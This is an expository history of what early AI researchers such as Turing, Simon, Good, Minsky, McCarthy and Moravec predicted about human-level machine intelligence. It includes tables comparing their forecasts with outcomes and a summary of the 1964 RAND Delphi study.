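# What early AI researchers expected of general machine intelligence, and how their expectations compare with today's

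## What did the founders of AI set out to build?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as reasoning, learning and using language. The name dates from 1955, when four researchers in the United States used it in a funding proposal for a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Over the next three decades, some founders of the field predicted that machines would soon match people in all mental work, and a few named a year. Others thought such machines were possible but gave no date, and some doubted that the field was making progress toward them.

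A machine has human-level machine intelligence if it can do about everything a human mind can do. Much the same goal is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that the researchers of the 1960s to 1980s did not use. Both terms imply breadth, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

### Symbolic AI and connectionism

Researchers pursued this goal in two main ways. One was symbolic AI, in which a program represents knowledge as symbols and reasons by applying explicit rules to them. Suppose a program holds the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. It applies the rule to the facts and adds the new fact that Ann is Carla's grandparent. A person wrote the rule, and anyone can read it and follow each step.

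Real programs had far more steps to choose from. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised with the programmer Clifford Shaw in the mid-1950s, proved theorems in logic. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a June 2023 historical column in Communications of the ACM, the program treated reasoning as a tree whose branches were possible sequences of operations. It used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches, a technique called heuristic search.

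Connectionism uses networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and the machine learns the strengths of the connections from examples. For instance, a single unit connected to a square of nine lamps might have to respond when the lamps show a T but not when they show an L. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight. The unit adds up the weights of the lit lamps and responds if the total passes a threshold. If it fails to respond to a T, the training procedure raises the weights of the lit lamps a little, and if it responds to an L, the procedure lowers them. After enough examples, the unit can tell the letters apart without anyone having written a definition of a T.

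The symbolic school came to dominate. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, points out that four of the first winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, were AI researchers who favoured symbols (Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon). Newell later described a field that he and his fellow winners had defined around symbols, with the network researchers on the other side of a divide, but that divide hardly existed in 1955.

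### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, mostly for salaries, so that ten people could study artificial intelligence for two months in the summer of 1956. The four applicants were John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky of Harvard, who had built a machine to simulate learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They planned to work from the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it.

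They then set out seven problems. The second was language. They speculated that people do much of their thinking by manipulating words according to "rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture", which is the premise of symbolic AI, but admitted that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples. The third was neuron nets. They asked how to arrange hypothetical neurons to form concepts, and reported that they had partial results but needed more theory. Other problems were self-improvement, forming abstractions from sensory data, and the role of randomness in creative thinking. A machine can also solve a well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in order, but McCarthy and his co-signatories knew that this was inefficient and wanted a theory of how much calculation a problem requires.

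The remaining entry is about computers. The four wrote that existing machines might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of the machines.

Each signatory added his own plan, and these plans deal more with brains and learning than with logic. Shannon wanted to build simple artificial environments and brain models matched to them, then work up in easy stages to activities such as theorem proving and chess. Minsky described a machine that learns by trial and error and gradually builds an internal model of its surroundings, where it can try out solutions before acting. Rochester wanted to make a machine show originality. He had worked on simulations of neuron nets, and reported that too many links between neuron activity and problem solving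 were unknown for the approach to work yet. Only McCarthy began from language. He hoped to construct an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress.

The proposal's only collective forecast with a date is modest. McCarthy and his co-signatories thought that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems by working together for a summer. They did not promise to solve any of the problems or to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Rochester declined to predict what stage his own work would have reached by then.

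Popular accounts often exaggerate the founders' aims. The University of Sydney's *AI was born at a US summer camp 68 years ago* (2024) describes the Dartmouth scientists as convinced that they could solve the problem of machine intelligence "in a single summer". Judith Hertog, writing in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, presents McCarthy as hoping to have a model of "the thinking machine" nearly ready to program by summer 1956, but Minsky wrote the sentence she quotes, and he was describing his trial-and-error learner.

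Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) make a more careful criticism in *AI prediction case study 1*. They found no excessive optimism in the full text and thought the research plan well constructed, but still judged its predictions "very wrong" because every task on the list proved much harder than the four had supposed and none was complete in 2013. They think the underlying mistake was to assume that, because a formal model could capture part of the four's informal understanding of certain concepts, it could capture all of it. They also point out that the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. These are fair objections to the confidence behind the proposal, but they do not show that it forecast human-level intelligence by the end of August 1956. The verdict that the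 tasks were unfinished also predates today's language models.

### What happened that summer

The Rockefeller Foundation was cautious. Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks and called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field his colleagues found hard to grasp, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff reconstructs the workshop mainly from the notes of one participant, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It ran for about eight weeks, from roughly 18 June to 17 August, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. A typical session had between three and eight people. In August McCarthy asked the others whether they would take up chess as a common project. Minsky was firmly against it, Shannon doubted its relevance,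 and no group project followed.

McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that there had been no real joint work and that people already in the field had mostly carried on as before. The only results from working programs came from Newell, Simon and Shaw, who had a logic program, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. McCarthy could name two later achievements that grew out of the summer: an IBM program that proved geometry theorems, finished by 1959, and his own programming language, Lisp. He called the direct scientific result "meager". By his account, even the modest forecast of a significant advance was somewhat hopeful, though he credited the workshop with naming the field and publicly setting its long-term goal.

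The Dartmouth workshop also coincided with a shift towards symbolic methods. Minsky arrived with theories about learning in neural networks and afterwards turned to symbols. He later wrote that Ray Solomonoff's scheme for symbolic induction, in which a machine would generalise from worked examples, had "completely replaced" his older approach. Grace Solomonoff gives Newell and Simon the larger part in the shift across the field as a whole.

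### Possible, by this method, by this date

Most discussions of early AI conflate three claims: that human-level machine intelligence is possible, that a particular method leads to it, and that it will arrive by a particular date. Each needs its own evidence. If the date passes without such a machine, the forecast has failed, but the machine may still be possible and the method may even be sound. A program that proves theorems shows that its method works on theorems, but it takes further argument to show that the method would work for everything else minds do.

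In the Dartmouth proposal, the claim about what is possible is easy to separate from the guesses about method. The conjecture concerns what a machine could do "in principle", while the seven problems and four research plans suggest several different approaches.

Rochester, one of the four founding signatories, most clearly separated the claim that a machine could be given originality from claims about how and when. He saw two reasonable approaches. A researcher could find out how the brain produces originality and copy the mechanism, or could take a class of real problems that require originality and look for a program that solves them. He thought either would probably succeed eventually, but he could not tell which would be quicker, or "how many years or generations it would take". He was writing only about originality, so the passage is not a forecast of AGI.

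Others at the workshop made similar distinctions. Solomonoff reproduces Ray's private summary, in which he rated most of the thinking in the field as poor but allowed that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine by working on more and more interesting special problems. He preferred to study many easy problems lightly and find out what they had in common. He also recorded that Julian Bigelow, an engineer at the workshop, was less optimistic than some about how good thinking machines could become within a few years, which is a doubt about timing rather than about whether such machines were possible.

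### A goal without an agreed test

The founders had no test they all accepted for whether a machine had achieved general intelligence, which makes their forecasts hard to score. A mailing list that McCarthy sent round after the workshop defined the problem as getting a machine to do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. This definition leaves observers to judge what counts as intelligent. It does not specify how many kinds of behaviour the machine must manage, or how well, so a machine that did one clever thing could meet it.

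There were already competing standards for what counted as machine thinking, according to Communications of the ACM. Edmund Berkeley, whose *Giant Brains* (1949) was the first popular book on computers, considered a machine to be thinking if it handled information, passed it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. By that standard, thinking machines existed before the field had a name. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with the more tractable question of whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. Simon held that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll.

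Under Simon's definition, AI meant programming computers to do what existing methods could not, so every success moved a task out of AI and into ordinary computing. The first chess programs, for example, could barely complete a game, and programs on a phone now beat grandmasters, using methods quite unlike human thought. People responded by deciding that chess does not require intelligence. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that computers would master a task and get no credit for it, or could mistake a narrow success for progress towards general intelligence.

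Early AI researchers did not all describe the same machine. In 1960 Simon wrote of substituting machines for "any and all human functions in organizations", according to Communications of the ACM, and in 1965 of machines capable of "any work a man can do". Both phrases are at least as demanding as human-level machine intelligence, and the second, taken literally, goes beyond it because it includes manual work. A critic can check both occupation by occupation. Minsky's 1967 phrase, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved", is much looser because it doesn't specify what the problem includes or how much of it may remain. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", which would be above the human level. In a passage quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, he imagined progress from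 a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one at the level of "the baby Newton and better". The term AGI, as used now, is closest to Simon's phrases, but usually excludes manual labour.

### An outline of the period

Many histories place a first "AI winter", a period of falling funding and interest, between 1974 and 1980. An article in Communications of the ACM disputes this because membership of the main American interest group for AI almost tripled between 1973 and 1978. The slump of the late 1980s is undisputed. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, traces it to the collapse of the boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow field.

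| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop |
| 1958 | McCarthy and Minsky start an AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, a trainable network |
| 1969 | Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple networks |
| 1973 | James Lighthill's critical report on AI research in Britain |
| 1980s | Boom in expert systems |
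| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish their paper on backpropagation, a way to train networks of several layers |
| Late 1980s | Decline in funding and interest |

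## What dates did researchers give for human-level machines?

Few early researchers published a forecast that named a year or a number of years. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project (the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving), used a collection of 65, only five of which came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Later histories quote these five repeatedly, often without the conditions that the forecasters attached.

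### Turing's fifty years

Alan Turing's 1950 forecast was about conversation, not general intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions.

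Turing also checked whether programmers could do the work in that time. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, thought most of the storage held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

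By 2000 many personal computers had the 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of memory that Turing had predicted, but no program had reached his predicted score. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that interrogators judged GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to adopt a human persona, to be the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. The achievement therefore came up to 25 years later than Turing predicted.

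Turing was much more cautious about anything nearer to human-level intelligence. In a 1951 talk quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", but he did not say when it would start. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the imitation game with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years, which means 2052 or later. This makes him one of the most cautious forecasters of the period.

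### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, set a much shorter deadline for four narrower achievements. The text is a talk that Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and he and Allen Newell had prepared its content together. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would:

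- be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

They also predicted that within the same ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer ..." (quoted in full by Gigerenzer and Goldstein).

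Simon admitted that the evidence behind these predictions was thin. He said that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few", in extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). His examples were a program that learned to tell two letters apart, another that played a fair game of checkers, several that could handle the rudiments of chess, and the Logic Theorist.

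The chess prediction is the easiest of the four to check. John McCarthy gave the best chess programs a tournament rating of about 1750 in a draft article for general readers that he had on file in May 1974, more than six years after the deadline. The master level began at 2200. Langlois reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) that Simon told an interviewer in 1994 that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the talk and almost exactly four times the ten years Simon had predicted.

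Simon judged the other three predictions generously. In his draft, McCarthy called the results of computer theorem proving laughable next to those of human mathematicians, except in a few special areas, though one program had found a few results before anyone obtained them by hand. The music prediction has no clear test, because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to approve or how many. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in 1957, and a judge Simon considered competent had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. In psychology, Simon continued to regard programs as theories of thought, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that almost anyone else would have found this claim bold, and most psychologists in 1967 were not writing their theories as programs.

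Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, immediately complained about the talk to the journal that had published it. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) wrote that he had called the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and they answered each charge in turn.

A computer could have met all four predictions without having human-level intelligence. Simon and Newell came closest to forecasting human-level intelligence in another sentence, where they expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Muehlhauser finds the sentence unclear, but thinks that, read alongside the ten-year predictions, it suggests a wait of a few decades.

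### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon was more definite in 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted the passage in a 1965 book, and histories that cite the book give his deadline as 1985 instead of 1980.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate what Simon meant. Right after the famous line, Simon wrote that humans would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that required flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was describing anything like human-level machine intelligence.

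The doubt does not follow from the passage. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it even in a job that machines do better. Simon explained this in another 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois quotes. In his example, computers are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time therefore replaces 1,000 hours of human work on the accounts but only 100 on dictation. As long as computer time is scarce, a firm gets more done by giving the accounts to the machines and the dictation to people. Simon therefore expected firms to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

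He kept the two points separate in the disputed passage too, beginning the sentence about what machines could do with "Technologically" and the one about where people would work with "Economically".

Simon's other predictions in the essay on the corporation also favour the strong reading. He expected it to be technically possible in "much less than twenty-five years" to replace people with machines in every function in an organisation. He thought computers would duplicate the brain's problem solving within about a decade, but that replacing the eyes, hands and legs was much further off. These statements are consistent if he expected machines to match human problem solving by about 1970 and to do the physical work before 1985.

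A better reason for caution is that Simon wrote about machines in the plural, so a separate special-purpose machine for every job would fulfill his forecast. Human-level machine intelligence requires a single machine with the full range of mental abilities. Langlois expects industry to go on building narrow machines because they are cheaper, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. Simon's line is best read as a forecast that every job could be automated, which may or may not require a generally intelligent machine.

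The forecast failed on either reading, since machines could do only a small part of the work people did in both 1980 and 1985. Langlois nevertheless thinks the essay on the corporation has held up remarkably well as an account of how people and machines would divide work, with machines taking the routine tasks and people moving into design, maintenance, management and personal service.

### Good's moving date and the intelligence explosion

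Between 1959 and 1970, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, gave four different dates for human-level machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) asked how far a designer should imitate the brain. He listed fifteen properties of the brain and of mental life that might matter, from the number of neurons to people's feelings of pain and pleasure. He left the question open, so his date was a guess about a machine whose design he could not specify.

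As Muehlhauser quotes him, Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. But the guess applied only if someone built it within the next 100 years, which Good considered "odds on", or more likely than not. The dates alone make him sound more confident than he was, because he allowed a real chance that it would not happen within the century.

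He thought that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. He expected that an "explosion" would then occur, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work.

I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an intelligence explosion.

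By Good's definition, such a machine could outdo human designers. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not so much harder that progress slows down. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' design ability, they keep improving, but in smaller steps. Good's definition does not determine which would happen. It also leaves out the time and money needed to build each new machine, which might limit the pace even if the designs came quickly.

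In 1962 Good also argued that the hard part would be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He pointed out that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, and that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. Going from the lizard to a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much, but going on to the level of the infant Newton would add only a small percentage. Researchers who began with chess and theorems took nearly the opposite approach, but Good arrived at a date as early as theirs. He guessed 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion.

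By 1965 Good no longer named a single year, but he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. In 1970 he moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years. The middle of that range was 24 years away, compared with 20 years for his 1959 estimate.

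All four of Good's dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. He was predicting a more capable machine than Simon was, because surpassing every person at every intellectual activity is well above human level. Good expected such a machine to arrive soon after human-level machines, so he had little reason to date them separately.

### Minsky and the Life article

Marvin Minsky was confident that machines could surpass people, but he was vague about when. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. The word "may" makes the prediction nearly impossible to refute. No machine had surpassed people in general intelligence by the time Minsky died in 2016.

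Minsky was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation or understand a children's story, so the forecast failed on any reasonable reading of "few".

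In November 1970, Life magazine published Brad Darrach's "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", about a mobile robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", though Minsky denied giving that date. According to the quotation, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

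Muehlhauser collected strong evidence against the quotation. Two histories of AI, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky denied the statement when he saw it in print and wrote a rebuttal. Minsky said again in an interview published in 1997 that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael said Darrach had described the robot hurrying down a hall, though the team was changing computer systems during his visit and never demonstrated anything for him. The article misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and gives Turing's first name as Ronald. It also describes the robot as able to explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, though Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

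However, Darrach printed the words as a direct quotation and wrote that he had checked them with other researchers. He reported that many of them found the timetable somewhat wishful and asked for 15 years instead. The timetable is also closer to Minsky's earlier views than Minsky later implied. He said in the 1997 interview that in those days he had believed in "realism", meaning McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that joke dates from 1981, and the range is hard to reconcile with Minsky's conviction in 1967 that a generation would be enough. Nobody seems to have produced a copy of the rebuttal, so it is unknown how much of the quotation it denied.

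Darrach's check with other researchers adds little, because it also relies on his reporting. His article has so many errors that it is poor evidence for anyone's exact words, so historians should not count "three to eight years" as a forecast by Minsky. Minsky's denial is much better evidence that he didn't make this forecast than that he expected a long wait.

### McCarthy's refusal to give a date

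In his 1974 draft, McCarthy wrote that a program with human-level intelligence was not near and that nobody could estimate how far off it was. His reason was that researchers almost certainly needed some conceptual breakthroughs before they could even tell what programs they would have to write.

As an example of what was missing, he said a general intelligence would have to know about events in time, the effects of its own actions and other people's, material objects, and how to obtain knowledge. This was only a sample, since nobody had managed to write a complete list, "more from confusion than from lack of diligence". Without a complete list, there is no basis for estimating the remaining work. He thought discussing what society should do with intelligent machines was like writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits.

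In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article gave the same range for domestic robots. His 1977 answer is technically a forecast of between 1982 and 2477, but it was really a joking version of the 1974 refusal to give a date.

McCarthy may not always have been so careful. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had been a student at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory, wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded the lab in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called "then-plausible". This account is second-hand, since Moravec was a schoolboy in 1963, and Muehlhauser found no statement by McCarthy from that time that confirms it. He did find another hint of early optimism in McCarthy's remark at a 2006 conference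 that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Muehlhauser guesses that in the early years McCarthy expected much the same as Simon and Minsky.

The ten-year goal attributed to McCarthy is compatible with the 1974 draft if he changed his mind after ten years of running a laboratory. A goal is also not quite a forecast, because a director can try to build something in a decade while knowing that the attempt may fail. The ten-year figure is worth recording as a report about McCarthy, but not as his own prediction.

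### Dates from computer hardware

Forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s instead estimated how much computing the brain does and extended the trend in computer power to the year when a machine would match the brain. The collection that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, an AI researcher at the computer maker Thinking Machines. All three use this method, and Muehlhauser sees little connection between them and the excitement about expert systems at the time.

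Moravec set out his calculation most fully in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers knew roughly what it does and robot builders had written programs to do similar things. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, some ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 calculations to do the same job for one point. That gives:

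1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second.

Next Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons but about 100,000 times the volume. He took a compromise factor of 10,000 and concluded, "rashly" in his own word, that a computer doing 10¹³ calculations per second might do the brain's job.

The last step was the price. The best supercomputers of 1988 were about 1,000 times too slow by this estimate. The computing power that a dollar could buy had risen about a thousandfold every twenty years, so Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ before 2010. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. (At exactly that rate the second date would fall a few years later, because going from $10 million to $1,000 is a factor of 10,000.)

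Computing hardware reached the prices Moravec forecast on time or early. In 2003 Virginia Tech assembled a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million, and it ran at just over 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second. By 2017 a graphics card that cost about $700 could exceed 10¹³ simple operations per second. These are not exactly the calculations that Moravec counted, but they are close enough for the comparison.

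The scaling step is much less secure, since nobody can check whether the rest of the brain computes as the retina does. Scaling by neurons alone, or by volume alone, would have changed Moravec's estimate by a factor of ten. But that would have moved his dates by only about seven years, because if computing power per dollar grows a thousandfold in twenty years, it grows tenfold in a little under seven. In 1998 he raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, to 10¹⁴, and still expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

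The weak point is the assumption that intelligence would follow soon after the hardware. The supercomputer of 2003 had about as much power as Moravec thought a brain needed, and nobody knew how to program it to think. McCarthy had already objected in 1974 that research had not reached the point where faster computers alone would bring large advances.

Moravec did correct an older mistake, though. In 1961 Minsky had said that an IBM 704 with more memory might possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. The 704, a mid-1950s computer, could do about 12,000 additions a second. By Moravec's estimate, it was several hundred million times too slow. If he was even roughly right, no program that Simon, Minsky or McCarthy could have written for 1960s computers would have met their deadlines.

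### The forecasts side by side

The table lists each forecast by the year the forecaster stated it, except for the 1963 goal, which Moravec reported 25 years later. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the third column converts it to a calendar date.

| Made in | Forecaster and prediction | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing: a computer goes undetected at least 30% of the time in five-minute conversations | About 2000 | Late; achieved by 2025 |
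| 1952 | Turing: a machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later | Not yet due |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Late; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed test |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: most theories in psychology are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Missed, though Simon disagreed |
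| 1957 | Simon and Newell: machines handle the full range of human problems | "Visible future" | Too vague to score |
| 1959 | Good: a really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within 100 years | About 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon: machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon: computers duplicate the brain's problem solving | About 1970 | Missed |
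| 1960 | Simon: machines can fill every human function in organisations | Well before 1985 | Missed |
| 1961 | Minsky: machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Not in Minsky's own lifetime |
| 1962 | Good: machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1963 | McCarthy, as Moravec reported in 1988: a fully intelligent machine (a goal) | 1973 | Missed |
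| 1965 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky: the problem of AI is substantially solved | "Within a generation", so about 1992 to 1997 | Missed |
| 1970 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in Life: average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed; Minsky denied saying it |
| 1977 | McCarthy: human-level AI | 1982 to 2477 | Range still open |
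| 1978 | McCarthy: domestic robots | 1983 to 2478 | Range still open |
| 1988 | Moravec: a $10 million computer matches the brain's computing power | Before 2010 | Reached by 2003, on his estimate of the brain |
| 1988 | Moravec: a $1,000 computer matches the brain's computing power | By 2030 | Reached by about 2017, on the same estimate |

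## Were the optimists typical of their field?

By 1972 the optimists were a sizeable minority. In a poll that year, about a quarter of computer scientists expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, close to what Simon, Good and Minsky had forecast in the 1960s. About two-fifths thought it would take more than 50 years. Nobody has found an earlier poll on the question. The evidence for the 1950s and 1960s consists of remarks by individuals and one large forecasting study, most of whose participants seem to have worked outside AI.

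### Doubters in the early 1960s

Some people who knew computers well did not share the early hopes. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky argued for intelligent machines, but John Pierce, a research director at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was not persuaded. Pierce was open to new uses for computers, and had encouraged a colleague to program one to play music in 1957, the year Simon and Newell predicted that critics would soon admire music written by machines.

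In 1961 Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy and Minsky, described to the panel a chart of opinion about such machines drawn up by Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell. The chart suggests that opinion varied. Two years later Shannon said that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He accepted that they were possible but gave no specific date. If Hans Moravec's later account is right, McCarthy set out that same year to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, so two of the four Dartmouth signatories had come to expect very different things.

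In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. He accepted that machines might eventually do most thinking by themselves, and he intended the partnership for the years before that happened. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, but he added that the 15 might be "10 or 500".

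In 1962 Licklider took charge of the Pentagon office that became the main funder of American AI research. He funded much of the early work without having committed himself to an early date for general machine intelligence.

These few opinions show that some people within computing doubted the famous forecasts, as did outside critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but they cannot establish what most researchers believed. Doubt is also harder to find in the record than confidence, because someone who thinks general machine intelligence is far off has little reason to publish a date for it.

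### RAND's 1964 forecasting study

The first large group forecast to cover intelligent machines was a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, panel members answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The organisers hope members will learn from each other's reasons without deferring to forceful or famous members.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described a forecasting exercise at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered subjects from population to weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

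The automation panel forecast dates for 25 developments. Each member gave the year by which they thought a development had an even chance of happening, and Gordon and Helmer took the median. They stated the exact median for five developments and plotted the others on a chart in order of date, so each of those lies between two known years. The table gives the five exact medians and some of the others.

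| Development | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 | Partly met; US computers tracked airliners by the mid-1970s, but not every aircraft |
| Computers look up legal information | 1974 to 1979 | Early; the Lexis search service opened in 1973 |
| Automation of offices and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974 to 1979 | Missed |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | About 40 years late; common after Google adopted neural networks in 2016 |
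| Automated rapid transit | 1974 to 1979 | Roughly on time; driverless trains ran in Kobe, Japan, from 1981 |
| Widespread automatic decisions in management and planning | 1979 | Too vague to date |
| Widespread use of robots as household servants, refuse collectors and sewer inspectors | 1979 to 1990 | Missed |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Missed |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990 to 2010 | Missed; driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, on ordinary roads |
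| People extend their intelligence by connecting their brains to computers | 2010 | Missed |
| International agreements guarantee everyone a minimum income or its equivalent | 2024 | Missed |

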